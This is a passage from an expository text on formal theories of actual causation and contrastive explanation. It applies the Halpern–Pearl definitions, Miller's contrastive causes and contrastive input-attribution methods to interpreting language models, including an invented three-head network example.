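The three versions of the definition differ only in AC2. The original 2001 version lets us set the variables in W to any values, including ones they never had. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we suppose that Billy didn't throw, and then whether the bottle shatters depends on whether Suzy throws.

The first part of AC2 alone would make Billy's throw a cause too, since we could suppose that Suzy didn't throw. The original AC2 has a second part to prevent this. If X keeps its actual value and W has its new values, φ must still occur, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, his rock hits the bottle. But the bottle survives if we return BH to its actual value of 0, so Billy's throw fails the second part. Suzy's throw passes because her rock still hits the bottle when Billy doesn't throw,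 and returning variables to their actual values doesn't change that.

In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots another gun:

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. If B had shot and C hadn't, the prisoner would have died only if A had loaded the gun. The original Halpern–Pearl definition therefore counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, even though B never fired it.

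The updated 2005 version prevents this by requiring that φ still occur even when we make only some of the changes to W. If we stop C from shooting but leave B as he was, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so loading the gun is not a cause.

The modified 2015 version allows W to take only its actual values. This gives the same verdict more directly, because loading B's gun makes no difference as long as B doesn't shoot. It also removes the need for the second part of AC2, since if X and W both have their actual values, φ occurs as it actually did.

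### Overdetermination and parts of causes

The modified version gives a different kind of answer in cases of overdetermination. Halpern's example is a dry forest in which an arsonist drops a lit match and lightning strikes a tree. Either would have been enough to burn the forest down:

fire = lightning ∨ match

Under the original and updated versions, we may suppose that the arsonist didn't drop the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. Under the modified version, we can only hold the match at its actual value, and then the forest burns with or without lightning. We have to change both to prevent the fire, so the cause is the pair, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause.

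| Version | Values the witness may have | Bottle | Loading the gun that nobody fired | Lightning and match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any, if φ survives a further test | Suzy's throw only | Cause | Each is a cause |
| Updated (2005) | Any, if φ survives a stricter test | Suzy's throw only | Not a cause | Each is a cause |
| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | Suzy's throw only | Not a cause | The pair is the cause |

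If the forest burns only when there is both lightning and a match, each is a but-for cause and all three versions agree. The modified version, unlike the older two, therefore distinguishes a fire that needed both from a fire that needed only one. Halpern also proved that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two. The difference may matter less in practice, because some later authors count a part of a cause as a cause, as Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) do in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*.

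Unequal contributions are harder to judge. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the deaths are overdetermined, and the modified version counts the pair as the cause. If it takes 80, only A dumped enough to kill the fish alone, and only A is a cause under the modified version. Under the older versions, whether B is also a cause depends on how much A could have dumped instead. B is a cause if A could have dumped 40 kilograms, because B's 60 would then have made the difference, but not if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. Halpern doubts that there is a clear right answer, but notes that the law would typically treat B as having contributed.

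Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, finds the same sort of dependence in the modified version. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, doing so would have saved him, so Julie's dose is the cause and Jane's is not even part of it. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would have survived only if both doses had been different, so Jane's dose is part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's causal status should depend on what Julie could have done instead, and proposes regarding a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence of preemption.

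This is a strong objection to reading "not a cause" as "contributed nothing". Going back to an older version of the definition doesn't solve the problem, as the river example shows.

### Degree of responsibility

All three versions give yes-or-no verdicts. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of degree. If X = x is not a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is

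1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables in the witness that we must change from their actual values to make φ depend on X. The measure was designed for the original version, in which such changes are allowed.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. One voter's choice makes no difference until five others switch sides and make the result 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5 instead, each of the six has a degree of 1. If the vote is 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501. The degrees in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6, so they aren't shares of a total, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that degrees of responsibility don't behave like probabilities. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), they agree, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility.

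Chockler and Halpern say that Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which settings the model allows. They first give it as 1/2, because we have to make one change, supposing that Billy didn't throw. But k counts only variables that we change from their actual values. If we use BH = 0 as the witness, BH is already 0, so we change nothing, k is 0, and her degree is 1. To get 1/2, we have to rule out the case where Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses.

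Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected an action to have, given what the agent knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

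### Explanations and what the questioner doesn't know

The definitions of actual cause assume that we know all the relevant facts and want to pick out the causes. The second part of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2008) gives a separate definition of explanation, which depends on what the questioner doesn't know. Suppose someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If they already know that he worked with asbestos for years, telling them so explains nothing, but describing how asbestos fibres cause cancer may help. Someone who knows how asbestos causes cancer but not where he worked needs only to be told that he worked with it.

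In the basic definition, the questioner knows the equations but is uncertain about the context. Let 𝒦 be the set of contexts that the questioner thinks possible. X = x is an explanation of φ relative to 𝒦 under four conditions:

- **EX1.** φ occurs in every context in 𝒦.
- **EX2.** In every context in 𝒦 where X = x is true, it meets AC1 and AC2 for φ.
- **EX3.** No smaller part of X meets EX2.
- **EX4.** X = x is true in at least one context in 𝒦 and false in at least one other.

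Suppose two arsonists each dropped a match in a forest, and the questioner thinks one arsonist, both, or lightning might have caused the fire. If one match was enough, "the first arsonist dropped a match" is an explanation. If it took two matches, only the two together explain the fire, even though each was a cause. Naming one arsonist would make the questioner ask who the other was.

Many everyday explanations only come close to meeting these conditions. Victoria's holiday in the Canary Islands seems to explain her tan, but she might have had bad weather there and gone to a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation. They measure its goodness by the probability that it meets the conditions for causing the tan, given that she took it. If the probability that it was sunny is 0.9, the goodness is 0.9.

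Halpern and Pearl point out that adding a variable can create an explanation where there was none. Suppose a television sometimes has no picture for unknown reasons. If we add a variable for "the unknown fault", that variable can explain the missing picture. They compare this to introducing gods to explain mysterious events, and to naming a cluster of symptoms so that the name can serve as an explanation. An explanation can therefore meet the definition without being informative.

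EX4 requires an explanation to be true in some contexts in 𝒦 and false in others, so nothing has an explanation if 𝒦 contains only one context. This is the case for a researcher who knows a neural network's prompt and weights. Halpern and Pearl's more general definition lets an explanation include information about the causal model, which helps if the researcher doesn't know the model. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use Halpern's later revision of the definition, which requires that setting X to x would bring about φ in every context in 𝒦 and allows the questioner to already know that X = x.

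### How hard it is to find a cause

To test one variable under the modified version, we may have to try every set of other variables as the witness. If we treat GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as the variables, there are 2^143 possible witnesses for a single head, or about 10^43. Computer scientists have worked out how hard the problem is in the worst case for each version:

| Version | Complexity of checking a proposed cause |
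|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete if every variable has two values; Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete; NP-complete for a single variable |

A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer always has a proof that we can check quickly. For a single variable under the modified version, the proof is a witness and an alternative value, and checking it takes one pass through the equations. If the proposed cause has several variables, we must also show that no smaller subset of them meets the same condition. This second problem is in co-NP, which means that a "no" answer always has a proof that we can check quickly. D₁ᴾ is the class of problems that combine one NP condition with one co-NP condition.

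Under the older versions, checking a proposed witness is itself hard, because φ must still hold under many further combinations of changes. This puts the problem one level higher, in Σ₂ᴾ for the original version and D₂ᴾ for the updated one. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) proved the D₂ᴾ result in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*. The classes differ because a cause under the original version is always a single variable, so AC3 needs no checking. People thought the same was true of the updated version until Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that its causes can include several variables.

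Some cases remain practical despite these results. Reyd and colleagues search for causes approximately, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) finds them exactly for small sets of inputs.

### Verdicts that depend on the choice of variables

If we leave SH and BH out of the model of the bottle, the remaining equation is BS = ST ∨ BT. This has the same form as the equation for the forest fire, so nothing in the model distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model of preemption must contain a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. They compare this to evidence in court. To show that X's shot killed someone and Y's did not, a lawyer might point to the side of the body where the bullet entered.

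One could object that including a variable for whose rock hit the bottle builds the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl reply with a second model, whose variables record only whether a rock hits the bottle at a given time and whether the bottle has shattered by then:

hit at time i = throw at time i ∧ ¬(shattered by time i − 1)

shattered by time i = shattered by time i − 1 ∨ hit at time i

These equations apply to any throw at any time, whoever makes it. If Suzy throws at time 1 and Billy at time 2, only Suzy's throw is a cause.

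Other additions are harder to defend. In the forest fire, Halpern adds a variable B for "the match was dropped and there was no lightning", and changes the equation for the fire to

fire = lightning ∨ B

The forest burns in the same circumstances as before. But B's actual value is 0, and if we hold it there and remove the lightning, there is no fire. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match is not part of any cause. We could have reversed these verdicts by instead adding a variable for lightning without a match.

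Halpern regards this as a strength, because someone who includes B must care about how the fire started, but only about whether it was due to lightning. Similarly, Halpern and Pearl think people who disagree about a cause should be arguing about which model is better. This is a good reply for the bottle, because Suzy's rock hit it and Billy's didn't. It is less convincing for the fire, where nothing about the forest favours B over its mirror image. Researchers have less room to invent variables for a neural network, but if they treat several attention heads as one variable, they may lose the difference that would separate a cause from its backup.

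### Normality

Another objection is that two cases can have the same equations and still seem different. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives:

survival = no poison ∨ antidote

The equation for the victim's survival has the same form as the equation for the forest fire, with "no poison" in place of lightning and "antidote" in place of the match. But most people would call the match a cause of the fire and would not say the antidote caused the victim to survive. No definition that uses only the equations can agree with both judgements. The antidote is a cause under the original and updated versions, and part of a cause, together with the assassin's change of heart, under the modified version.

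Halpern concluded in 2008 that causation must involve more than structural equations, and added information about what is normal. In a later version, which Halpern developed with Hitchcock, an imagined case can show that something is a cause only if that case is at least as normal as what actually happened. Showing that the antidote mattered requires imagining that the assassin poisoned the coffee and nobody added an antidote. Halpern argues that this case is not at least as normal as what happened, so the antidote is neither a cause nor part of one.

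The same rule helps if the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Under all three versions, the antidote is a cause of survival, since we can hold the poison in place and take the antidote away. Halpern rejects this imagined case as abnormal because, in the story, there would have been no poison without the antidote.

However, the modified version's argument that Suzy's throw is a cause also relies on a case that contradicts its story, because Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and doesn't hit it. If we rejected that case too, the smallest change that saved the bottle would be to stop both throws, so the pair of throws would be the cause and Billy's throw would be part of it. The older versions avoid this because they let us suppose that Billy didn't throw. Anyone who combines the modified version with a rule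 about normality therefore has to explain why Billy's miss is normal enough to consider and the unprompted poisoning isn't, and the equations don't supply that explanation.

Judgements of normality also affect which omissions count as causes. Billy promises to water Suzy's plant while she is away but forgets, and the plant dies. Vladimir Putin didn't water it either, and it would have lived if he had. Halpern and Pearl would exclude the possibility that Putin waters the plant as too ridiculous to consider, but they are less sure about excluding Suzy's sister, who has a key and came by the house. They accept that the modeller has to defend such choices.

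Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, argue that normality should be a matter of degree. Suppose someone drops a lit match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In a second case, the person is two hundred feet away, and the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station and starts the fire there. Dropping the match is an actual cause in both cases, because AC2 requires only that some witness exist. Urbaniak and colleagues replace this requirement with an average over possible witnesses, weighted by how likely each is to be relevant, so that unlikely circumstances can count for less. The analyst has to choose these weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting score is positive exactly when something is an actual cause. Sampling lets them estimate the score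 without checking every witness, although it can miss a cause that only a rare witness would reveal.

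## Where the two standards agree and where they part

The Halpern–Pearl definition contains a very broad foil in its condition AC2, although Reyd and colleagues list contrast among the things the definition doesn't explicitly consider. AC2 requires that changing X, with the witness held fixed, would have stopped φ from occurring, so the foil is "anything other than φ". If we ask what caused GPT-2 small to output "Mary", the alternative can be any other token in its vocabulary.

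Halpern and Pearl narrow the foil by replacing "φ does not occur" in AC2 with "φ′ occurs". This defines when X = x caused φ as opposed to φ′, where the two can't both happen. In one of their examples, heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and a forest burns down in June. Without the rain, it would have burned down in May. It seems absurd to say that the rain caused the fire when it only delayed it. Under the definition, the rain did not cause there to be a fire, but it did cause there to be a fire in June as opposed to May.

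Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build the same idea into the modified definition and add a contrast to the cause. X = x rather than x′ causes φ rather than φ′ if both X = x and φ occurred, and setting X to x′ while holding some witness at its actual values brings about φ′. As before, X must contain nothing unnecessary. They note that something is an actual cause in the ordinary sense exactly when it is a contrastive cause for some choice of x′ and φ′. For a single variable, this is because any change that prevents φ must bring about something else, which can serve as the foil φ′.

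The answer to a question with no stated foil therefore combines the answers to many narrower questions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) takes this approach for software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals. If someone asks an agent why it did something without naming an alternative, the answer includes every factor that explains the choice over at least one valid alternative.

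### Miller's two kinds of question

In *Contrastive explanation*, Tim Miller (2021) set out to express Lipton's difference condition in structural causal models. His earlier survey of more than 250 papers on how people explain things had convinced him that explanations are contrastive. He gives two reasons why contrast is useful. People tend to ask why something happened when they expected something else, so the foil reveals what they expected and what they may have misunderstood. A contrastive answer is also easier to give and to follow, because it can leave out every cause the fact and the foil share. For example, a beak, feathers and wings are good reasons for an image classifier to label a picture "crow", but poor reasons for it to choose "crow" over "magpie", since magpies have them too.

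Miller distinguishes two questions that the word "contrastive" can cover:

- **"Why P rather than Q?"** There is one situation, in which P happened, and Q is a hypothetical foil. Miller calls this a counterfactual question.
- **"Why P here but Q there?"** There are two situations, and P happened in one and Q in the other. Miller calls this a bi-factual question and calls Q a surrogate, since it did happen.

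The answer to either question is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, which gives the actual value of X and the value that goes with Q. Miller uses "partial cause" for all or part of an actual cause. For the first question, the pair must meet five conditions:

- **CC1.** X = x is a partial cause of P.
- **CC2.** Q is false.
- **CC3.** We can set some variables so as to create a hypothetical situation in which X = y is a partial cause of Q.
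- **CC4.** Every variable in X has a different value in x and y.
- **CC5.** X is as large as the other conditions allow.

CC4 is Miller's version of the difference condition. The second question needs only four conditions because it doesn't require constructing a hypothetical situation. X = x must be a partial cause of P in the first situation, and X = y must be a partial cause of Q in the second. The last two conditions stay the same.

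Miller's main example is a program that classifies arthropods by their features. In its table, bees and flies both have six legs and five compound eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The program outputs "Unknown" for any combination that isn't in the table. Having six legs is an actual cause of the output "Bee", because with any other number of legs the output would have been different. But it doesn't explain why the output was "Bee" rather than "Fly", since flies also have six legs. Miller gives two answers, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. Someone who knew only how many wings the animal had could give the second answer without being able to list the causes of "Bee". Miller takes this as evidence for Lipton's view that explaining "P rather than Q" is different from explaining "P and not-Q".

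The definition of Beckers and colleagues gives a different result in the same case. If we remove only the stinger, the program outputs "Unknown", so the stinger alone did not cause "Bee" rather than "Fly". To get "Fly", we have to change both the stinger and the wings, which makes them two parts of one cause. That pair isn't a cause of "Bee" in the ordinary sense, because changing either feature alone would have prevented "Bee". The equivalence that Beckers and colleagues state therefore holds for single variables but not always for sets of them.

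Miller also defines a contrastive explanation, which again depends on what the questioner doesn't know. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, show that this definition inherits problems from Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation. Suppose lightning alone can burn a forest down, and so can a match if someone has spilled benzine. The questioner knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match there was benzine too. Under the original definition, "lightning" does not explain the fire, but "lightning and no match" and "lightning and no benzine" both do. McAreavey and Liu repair Miller's definition by building it on later definitions of explanation. For a network whose prompt and weights we know, Miller's account of contrastive causes is more useful than his definition of explanation, because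 it doesn't require anyone to be uncertain about the facts.

### A network with three heads

An invented network can show where the two standards give different verdicts. It has three heads, A, B and G, each of which is either active (1) or inactive (0). The prompt determines A and G, and B is a backup that becomes active only when A is inactive:

B = 1 − A

The network chooses among three tokens, whose logits are

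Mary = 3·max(A, B) + 2G

John = 1 + 2G

the = 4 − 2G

The logit for "Mary" increases by three if A, B or both are active. G adds two to the logit for each name and subtracts two from the logit for "the", as a head might if it detected that a name should come next. The network outputs the token with the highest logit. Here A = 1, B = 0 and G = 1, so it outputs "Mary".

| Change | Mary | John | the | Output |
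|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | Mary |
| Set A to 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Mary |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | John |
| Set B to 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Mary |
| Set G to 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | the |

Setting A to 0 changes nothing, because B becomes active and supplies the same three points. But B was inactive in the actual run, and if we hold it at 0 while setting A to 0, "Mary" loses three points and "John" wins. A is therefore an actual cause of "Mary", with B as the witness, just as Suzy's throw was a cause of the shattering. G is a but-for cause, because setting it to 0 makes "the" win. B's being inactive is not a cause, because activating B doesn't change any logit, whatever we hold fixed.

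Someone could object that holding B at 0 puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, with A and B both inactive. Halpern and Pearl discuss an example from Ned Hall with the same structure. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has one variable for which track the train takes, flipping the switch does not cause the train to arrive. If each track has its own variable, we can hold the left-hand track at "unused" while we undo the flip. The train then has no track to take, so flipping the switch becomes a cause of its arrival. Halpern and Pearl defend this result by arguing that separate variables represent separate mechanisms, either of which could fail.

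That defence works well for heads, because an experimenter can set each one separately. It leaves some of the difficulty, since most people would say that A caused "Mary" but not that the switch caused the train to arrive. The difference seems to be that the switch only selects a track, whereas A supplies the three points itself and also keeps B inactive. In the two-track model, the train's presence on the right-hand track is also a cause of its arrival, and A resembles that track at least as much as the switch.

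### Which cause explains which contrast

A and G both caused "Mary", but they explain different contrasts. With B held at 0, removing A makes "John" win, so A explains why the output was "Mary" rather than "John". Removing G makes "the" win, so G explains why the output was "Mary" rather than "the". G does not explain why it was "Mary" rather than "John", because G raises both names' scores equally and "Mary" leads "John" by two points whether or not G is active.

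These verdicts depend on which token wins. Interpretability researchers more often measure a margin such as the logit difference, which can give a different verdict. The table shows the verdicts under both measures. In the rows for A, B is held at 0. The table omits B's own activity because it has no effect on any of these results.

| Question | Head | Output without it | Verdict by output | Change in margin | Verdict by margin |
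|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why "Mary"? | A | John | Cause | No single foil | None |
| Why "Mary"? | G | the | Cause | No single foil | None |
| Why "Mary" rather than "John"? | A | John | Cause | 2 to −1 | Contributed |
| Why "Mary" rather than "John"? | G | the | Not a cause | 2 to 2 | Did not contribute |
| Why "Mary" rather than "the"? | A | John | Not a cause | 3 to 0 | Contributed |
| Why "Mary" rather than "the"? | G | the | Cause | 3 to −1 | Contributed |

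The two measures disagree about whether A explains "Mary" rather than "the". Without A, "Mary" loses its entire three-point lead over "the", leaving both at 2. But "the" still doesn't win, because "John" has 3. A therefore isn't a cause of the network outputting "Mary" rather than "the", even though it accounts for the whole margin between them.

Neither measure is wrong, because they explain different events. The Halpern–Pearl definition applies to any event describable in the model's variables, including the event that "Mary" scored higher than "the". A is an actual cause of that event, since without A the two scores are equal, but it isn't a cause of "the" failing to be the output. Anyone who reports a margin as an explanation of an output is treating these two events as the same. Whenever there is a third token, "the" can fail to be the output even if "Mary" doesn't outscore it.

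Lipton suggested that when we ask "why P rather than Q?", we want a certain kind of explanation of P, given that either P or Q would happen. Miller formalizes this as the claim that the contrastive causes are the ordinary causes in a model where only P and Q are possible. We could create such a situation in a language model by ignoring every other token. If the invented network could output only "Mary" or "John", G would not be a cause of "Mary", and the sign of the logit difference would determine which name the network outputs.

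Whether G counts as a cause also depends on what we hold fixed. In the calculations above, the heads and the output are variables, and the logits are steps in working out the output. If the logits are variables too, we can hold "John" at 3 and "the" at 2 while we set G to 0. "Mary" then falls to 3 and ties with "John". If G had added three points to each name instead of two, "John" would have won this test, and G would count as a cause of "Mary" rather than "John" despite helping both equally. Holding the foil's score fixed removes the intended comparison between the two names, so a contrastive test has to let a change affect the foil as well as the fact.

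### One run or two

Miller's conditions for a single situation lead to the same conclusions about the heads. Head A meets them for "Mary" rather than "John", because A = 0 causes "John" in a hypothetical situation where B is also 0. Head G does not meet them, because "John" can never win while G is 0.

However, one of Miller's theorems fails for this network. According to the theorem, if we change all the contrastive causes that are consistent with one another to their foil values, the foil occurs. This works for the bee, which becomes a fly if we remove its stinger and two of its wings. In the network, the only head to change is A, and when we set A to 0 the output is still "Mary". (Formally, the output is also a cause of itself, and changing it directly would satisfy the theorem trivially.) The theorem fails where there is a backup because Miller's proof assumes that any further step needed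 must change some variable from its actual value. Here the further step is to keep B at the value it already has.

The question about two situations has a different limitation. Suppose that on a second prompt A is active but G isn't, so the network outputs "the". If we ask why it output "Mary" on the first prompt but "the" on the second, the answer is ⟨G = 1, G = 0⟩. A isn't part of the answer because it has the same value both times. But we can't ask why the network output "Mary" on this prompt but "John" on another, because no prompt makes it output "John". Either A or B is always active, so "Mary" is always exactly two points ahead of "John". We therefore have to intervene on B to show that A matters to the contrast between the two names, because comparing the network's ordinary runs can't show it.

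Miller's general definition allows the two situations to involve different models, such as a classifier before and after retraining. Suppose we copy the network but disable B permanently. On a prompt where A is inactive and G is active, the original outputs "Mary" and the copy outputs "John". The difference to cite is then in the equation for B, which is B = 1 − A in the original and B = 0 in the copy.

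In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, the philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Lipton's condition goes wrong when there is only one history, as there is for the thermometer. If a coin lands heads because it is heavily biased, the bias explains both why it landed heads and why it didn't land tails. Sober proposes instead that an explanation of P rather than Q must describe the causes of P and of not-Q, which may be the same, and must make P more probable than Q.

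This fits a single run of a network better than Lipton's wording does, and it is nearly equivalent to the contrastive version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. When the fact P and the foil Q exclude each other, any single variable that caused Q not to happen also caused P, because the change that would have brought about Q would have prevented P. So we can explain why the network output "Mary" rather than "John" by asking what caused it not to output "John", which was A and not G.

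Sober's requirement about probability matters when a language model samples its output instead of always choosing the token with the highest logit. In an example Sober discusses, a fifth of the balls in an urn are green, the rest are red, and someone draws a green one. The contents of the urn can explain why the ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red. With logits of 5, 3 and 2, the softmax formula gives "Mary" a probability of about 84%, "John" 11% and "the" 4%. If the network samples "John", then by Sober's standard its activations can explain why it output "John" rather than "the", but not why it output "John" rather than "Mary". To explain that, we would have to include the random number the computer used to choose the token.

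### Foils select causes and witnesses find them

Naming a foil and holding a witness fixed are independent choices. The next table lists the heads that count as causes of "Mary" under each combination.

| Test | Any other output as foil | "John" as foil | "the" as foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one head and let the others respond | G | None | G |
| Change one head and, if necessary, hold others at their actual values | A and G | A | G |

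Naming a foil only selects among the causes that a test has already found. Someone who removes one head at a time and asks why the output was "Mary" rather than "John" gets no answer, because B hides the effect of A. Holding B fixed reveals that effect, but it doesn't show why an explanation for someone who expected "John" should mention A rather than G.

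## Input attributions as answers to "why this output rather than that one?"

Attribution methods usually score each word of a prompt by its effect on the logit of the token the model chose. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) made three of these methods contrastive by scoring each word's effect on the difference between that logit and the logit of an alternative token.

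### From one logit to two

Here q_t is the logit of the token the model output (the fact), and q_f is the logit of the foil. Word i enters the model as a vector x_i. The gradient of q_t with respect to x_i gives the rate at which q_t changes with each number in x_i. The gradient norm sums the absolute values of these rates. Gradient × input multiplies each rate by the matching number in x_i and sums the results. Erasure sets x_i to zero, reruns the model and measures how far q_t falls. In the table, x₋ᵢ is the prompt with word i erased.

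| Method | Ordinary score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇q_t‖₁ | ‖∇(q_t − q_f)‖₁ |
| Gradient × input | ∇q_t · x_i | ∇(q_t − q_f) · x_i |
| Erasure | q_t(x) − q_t(x₋ᵢ) | [q_t(x) − q_t(x₋ᵢ)] − [q_f(x) − q_f(x₋ᵢ)] |

Erasure measures a real change in the output but requires a new run of the model for every word, while the gradient methods only estimate that change but use much less compute.

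For gradient × input and erasure, the contrastive score is the word's score for the fact minus its score for the foil. A word that raises both logits equally therefore scores zero, as head G would in the invented network. The contrastive gradient norm can't be calculated by this subtraction. It is also never negative, so it can't show which of the two tokens a word favours.

GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input gives its highest score to "from", the last word of the prompt. That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit just as well. The contrastive score picks out "dog" when we ask why the model output "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when we ask why it didn't output "walking", since people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

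Yin and Neubig then used the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils for common outputs and grouped the foils that produced similar explanations. When the output was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". GPT-2 seems to use much the same evidence to rule out all these words.

### What a high score shows about the foil

A high contrastive score doesn't show that a word meets Lipton's difference condition. The words in these three invented cases all have the same score:

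| Effect on the fact's logit | Effect on the foil's logit | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0 | 3 |
| +5 | +2 | 3 |
| 0 | −3 | 3 |

Only the first word raises the fact's logit without changing the foil's. The second raises both, so its presence doesn't distinguish the fact from the foil, although its larger effect on the fact might. The third only lowers the foil's logit. Sober would accept it as part of an explanation because it helps cause the foil not to happen. The contrastive score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but reporting the effects on the fact and the foil separately does.

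Scoring one word at a time, like Lewis's test, also doesn't show whether something similar favoured the foil. If the prompt were "Can you stop the dog and the baby from", the word "dog" should still favour "barking" over "crying" and so get a positive score, but "baby" would favour "crying". Citing "dog" would then be like citing the invitation from Monash when Oxford had sent one too. Words that strongly favour the foil get large negative scores, so a reader who sees only the highest positive scores will miss them.

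The sentence about the store names both Mary and John, so "because the prompt mentions Mary" is a poor answer to why GPT-2 small output "Mary" rather than "John", however high the attribution score for the word "Mary". The relevant difference is that "John" occurs twice and "Mary" only once.

### Do the scores find the right words?

Yin and Neubig tested their methods on BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong. They wrote rules to find the deciding word and checked how highly each method ranked it. Their main measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the deciding word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table gives some of the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Distance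 is the average number of words back from the prediction to the deciding word.

| What the sentences test | Distance | Random scores | Gradient × input | Contrastive | Erasure | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.964 |
| Verb agreement, with a distracting noun | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 |
| "Those lucky guys", not "guy" | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 |
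| "That grocery store", not "stores" | 1.00 | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 |

The full results cover 11 sets of sentences and three methods, or 33 comparisons for each model. On GPT-2, the contrastive version did better in 23 of them. All ten exceptions come from the four sets where the deciding word is usually right next to the prediction. Ordinary attributions tend to favour the last word of a prompt whatever the question is, so they may have done well on these sets by luck.

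The results were weaker for a second model, GPT-Neo, where the contrastive version did better in only 18 of the 33 comparisons. Contrastive gradient × input beat the ordinary version in just 3 of 11 sets. Contrastive erasure beat its ordinary version in 9 of 11 sets on both models, so the advantage is most consistent for the method that changes the input. The test assumes that a model relies on the words that grammatically determine the correct answer. If a model picked the right pronoun for some other reason, an accurate explanation would score poorly.

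Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw prompts with two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Gradient × input raised this to 64.0% and its contrastive version to 65.6%. Erasure raised it to 63.1% and contrastive erasure to 64.6%. Making an explanation contrastive added about 1.5 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). On the prompts where GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students did about as well as chance in every condition.

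The students' opinions changed more than their accuracy. They called ordinary erasure useful 47% of the time and contrastive erasure 65% of the time. These results are weak evidence that contrastive scores help people predict a model's output, and better evidence that people find them useful.

### Fewer possible outputs, smaller differences

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but many classifiers choose among only a few labels. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* that naming a foil makes much less difference when there are few labels. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs. When a model classified sentences as positive or negative, the ordinary and contrastive scores had a correlation above 0.99. We should expect this,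 because evidence for one of two labels is evidence against the other. If the two logits are always equal and opposite, subtracting the foil's logit from the chosen label's logit doubles it, which doubles every input's score.

They also had models classify biographies into five medical occupations. The correlations between ordinary and contrastive scores were 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. Unlike the other two, T5 generated its answer as text. Eberle and colleagues concluded that contrastive explanations are probably most useful for models that generate text, which agrees with Yin and Neubig.

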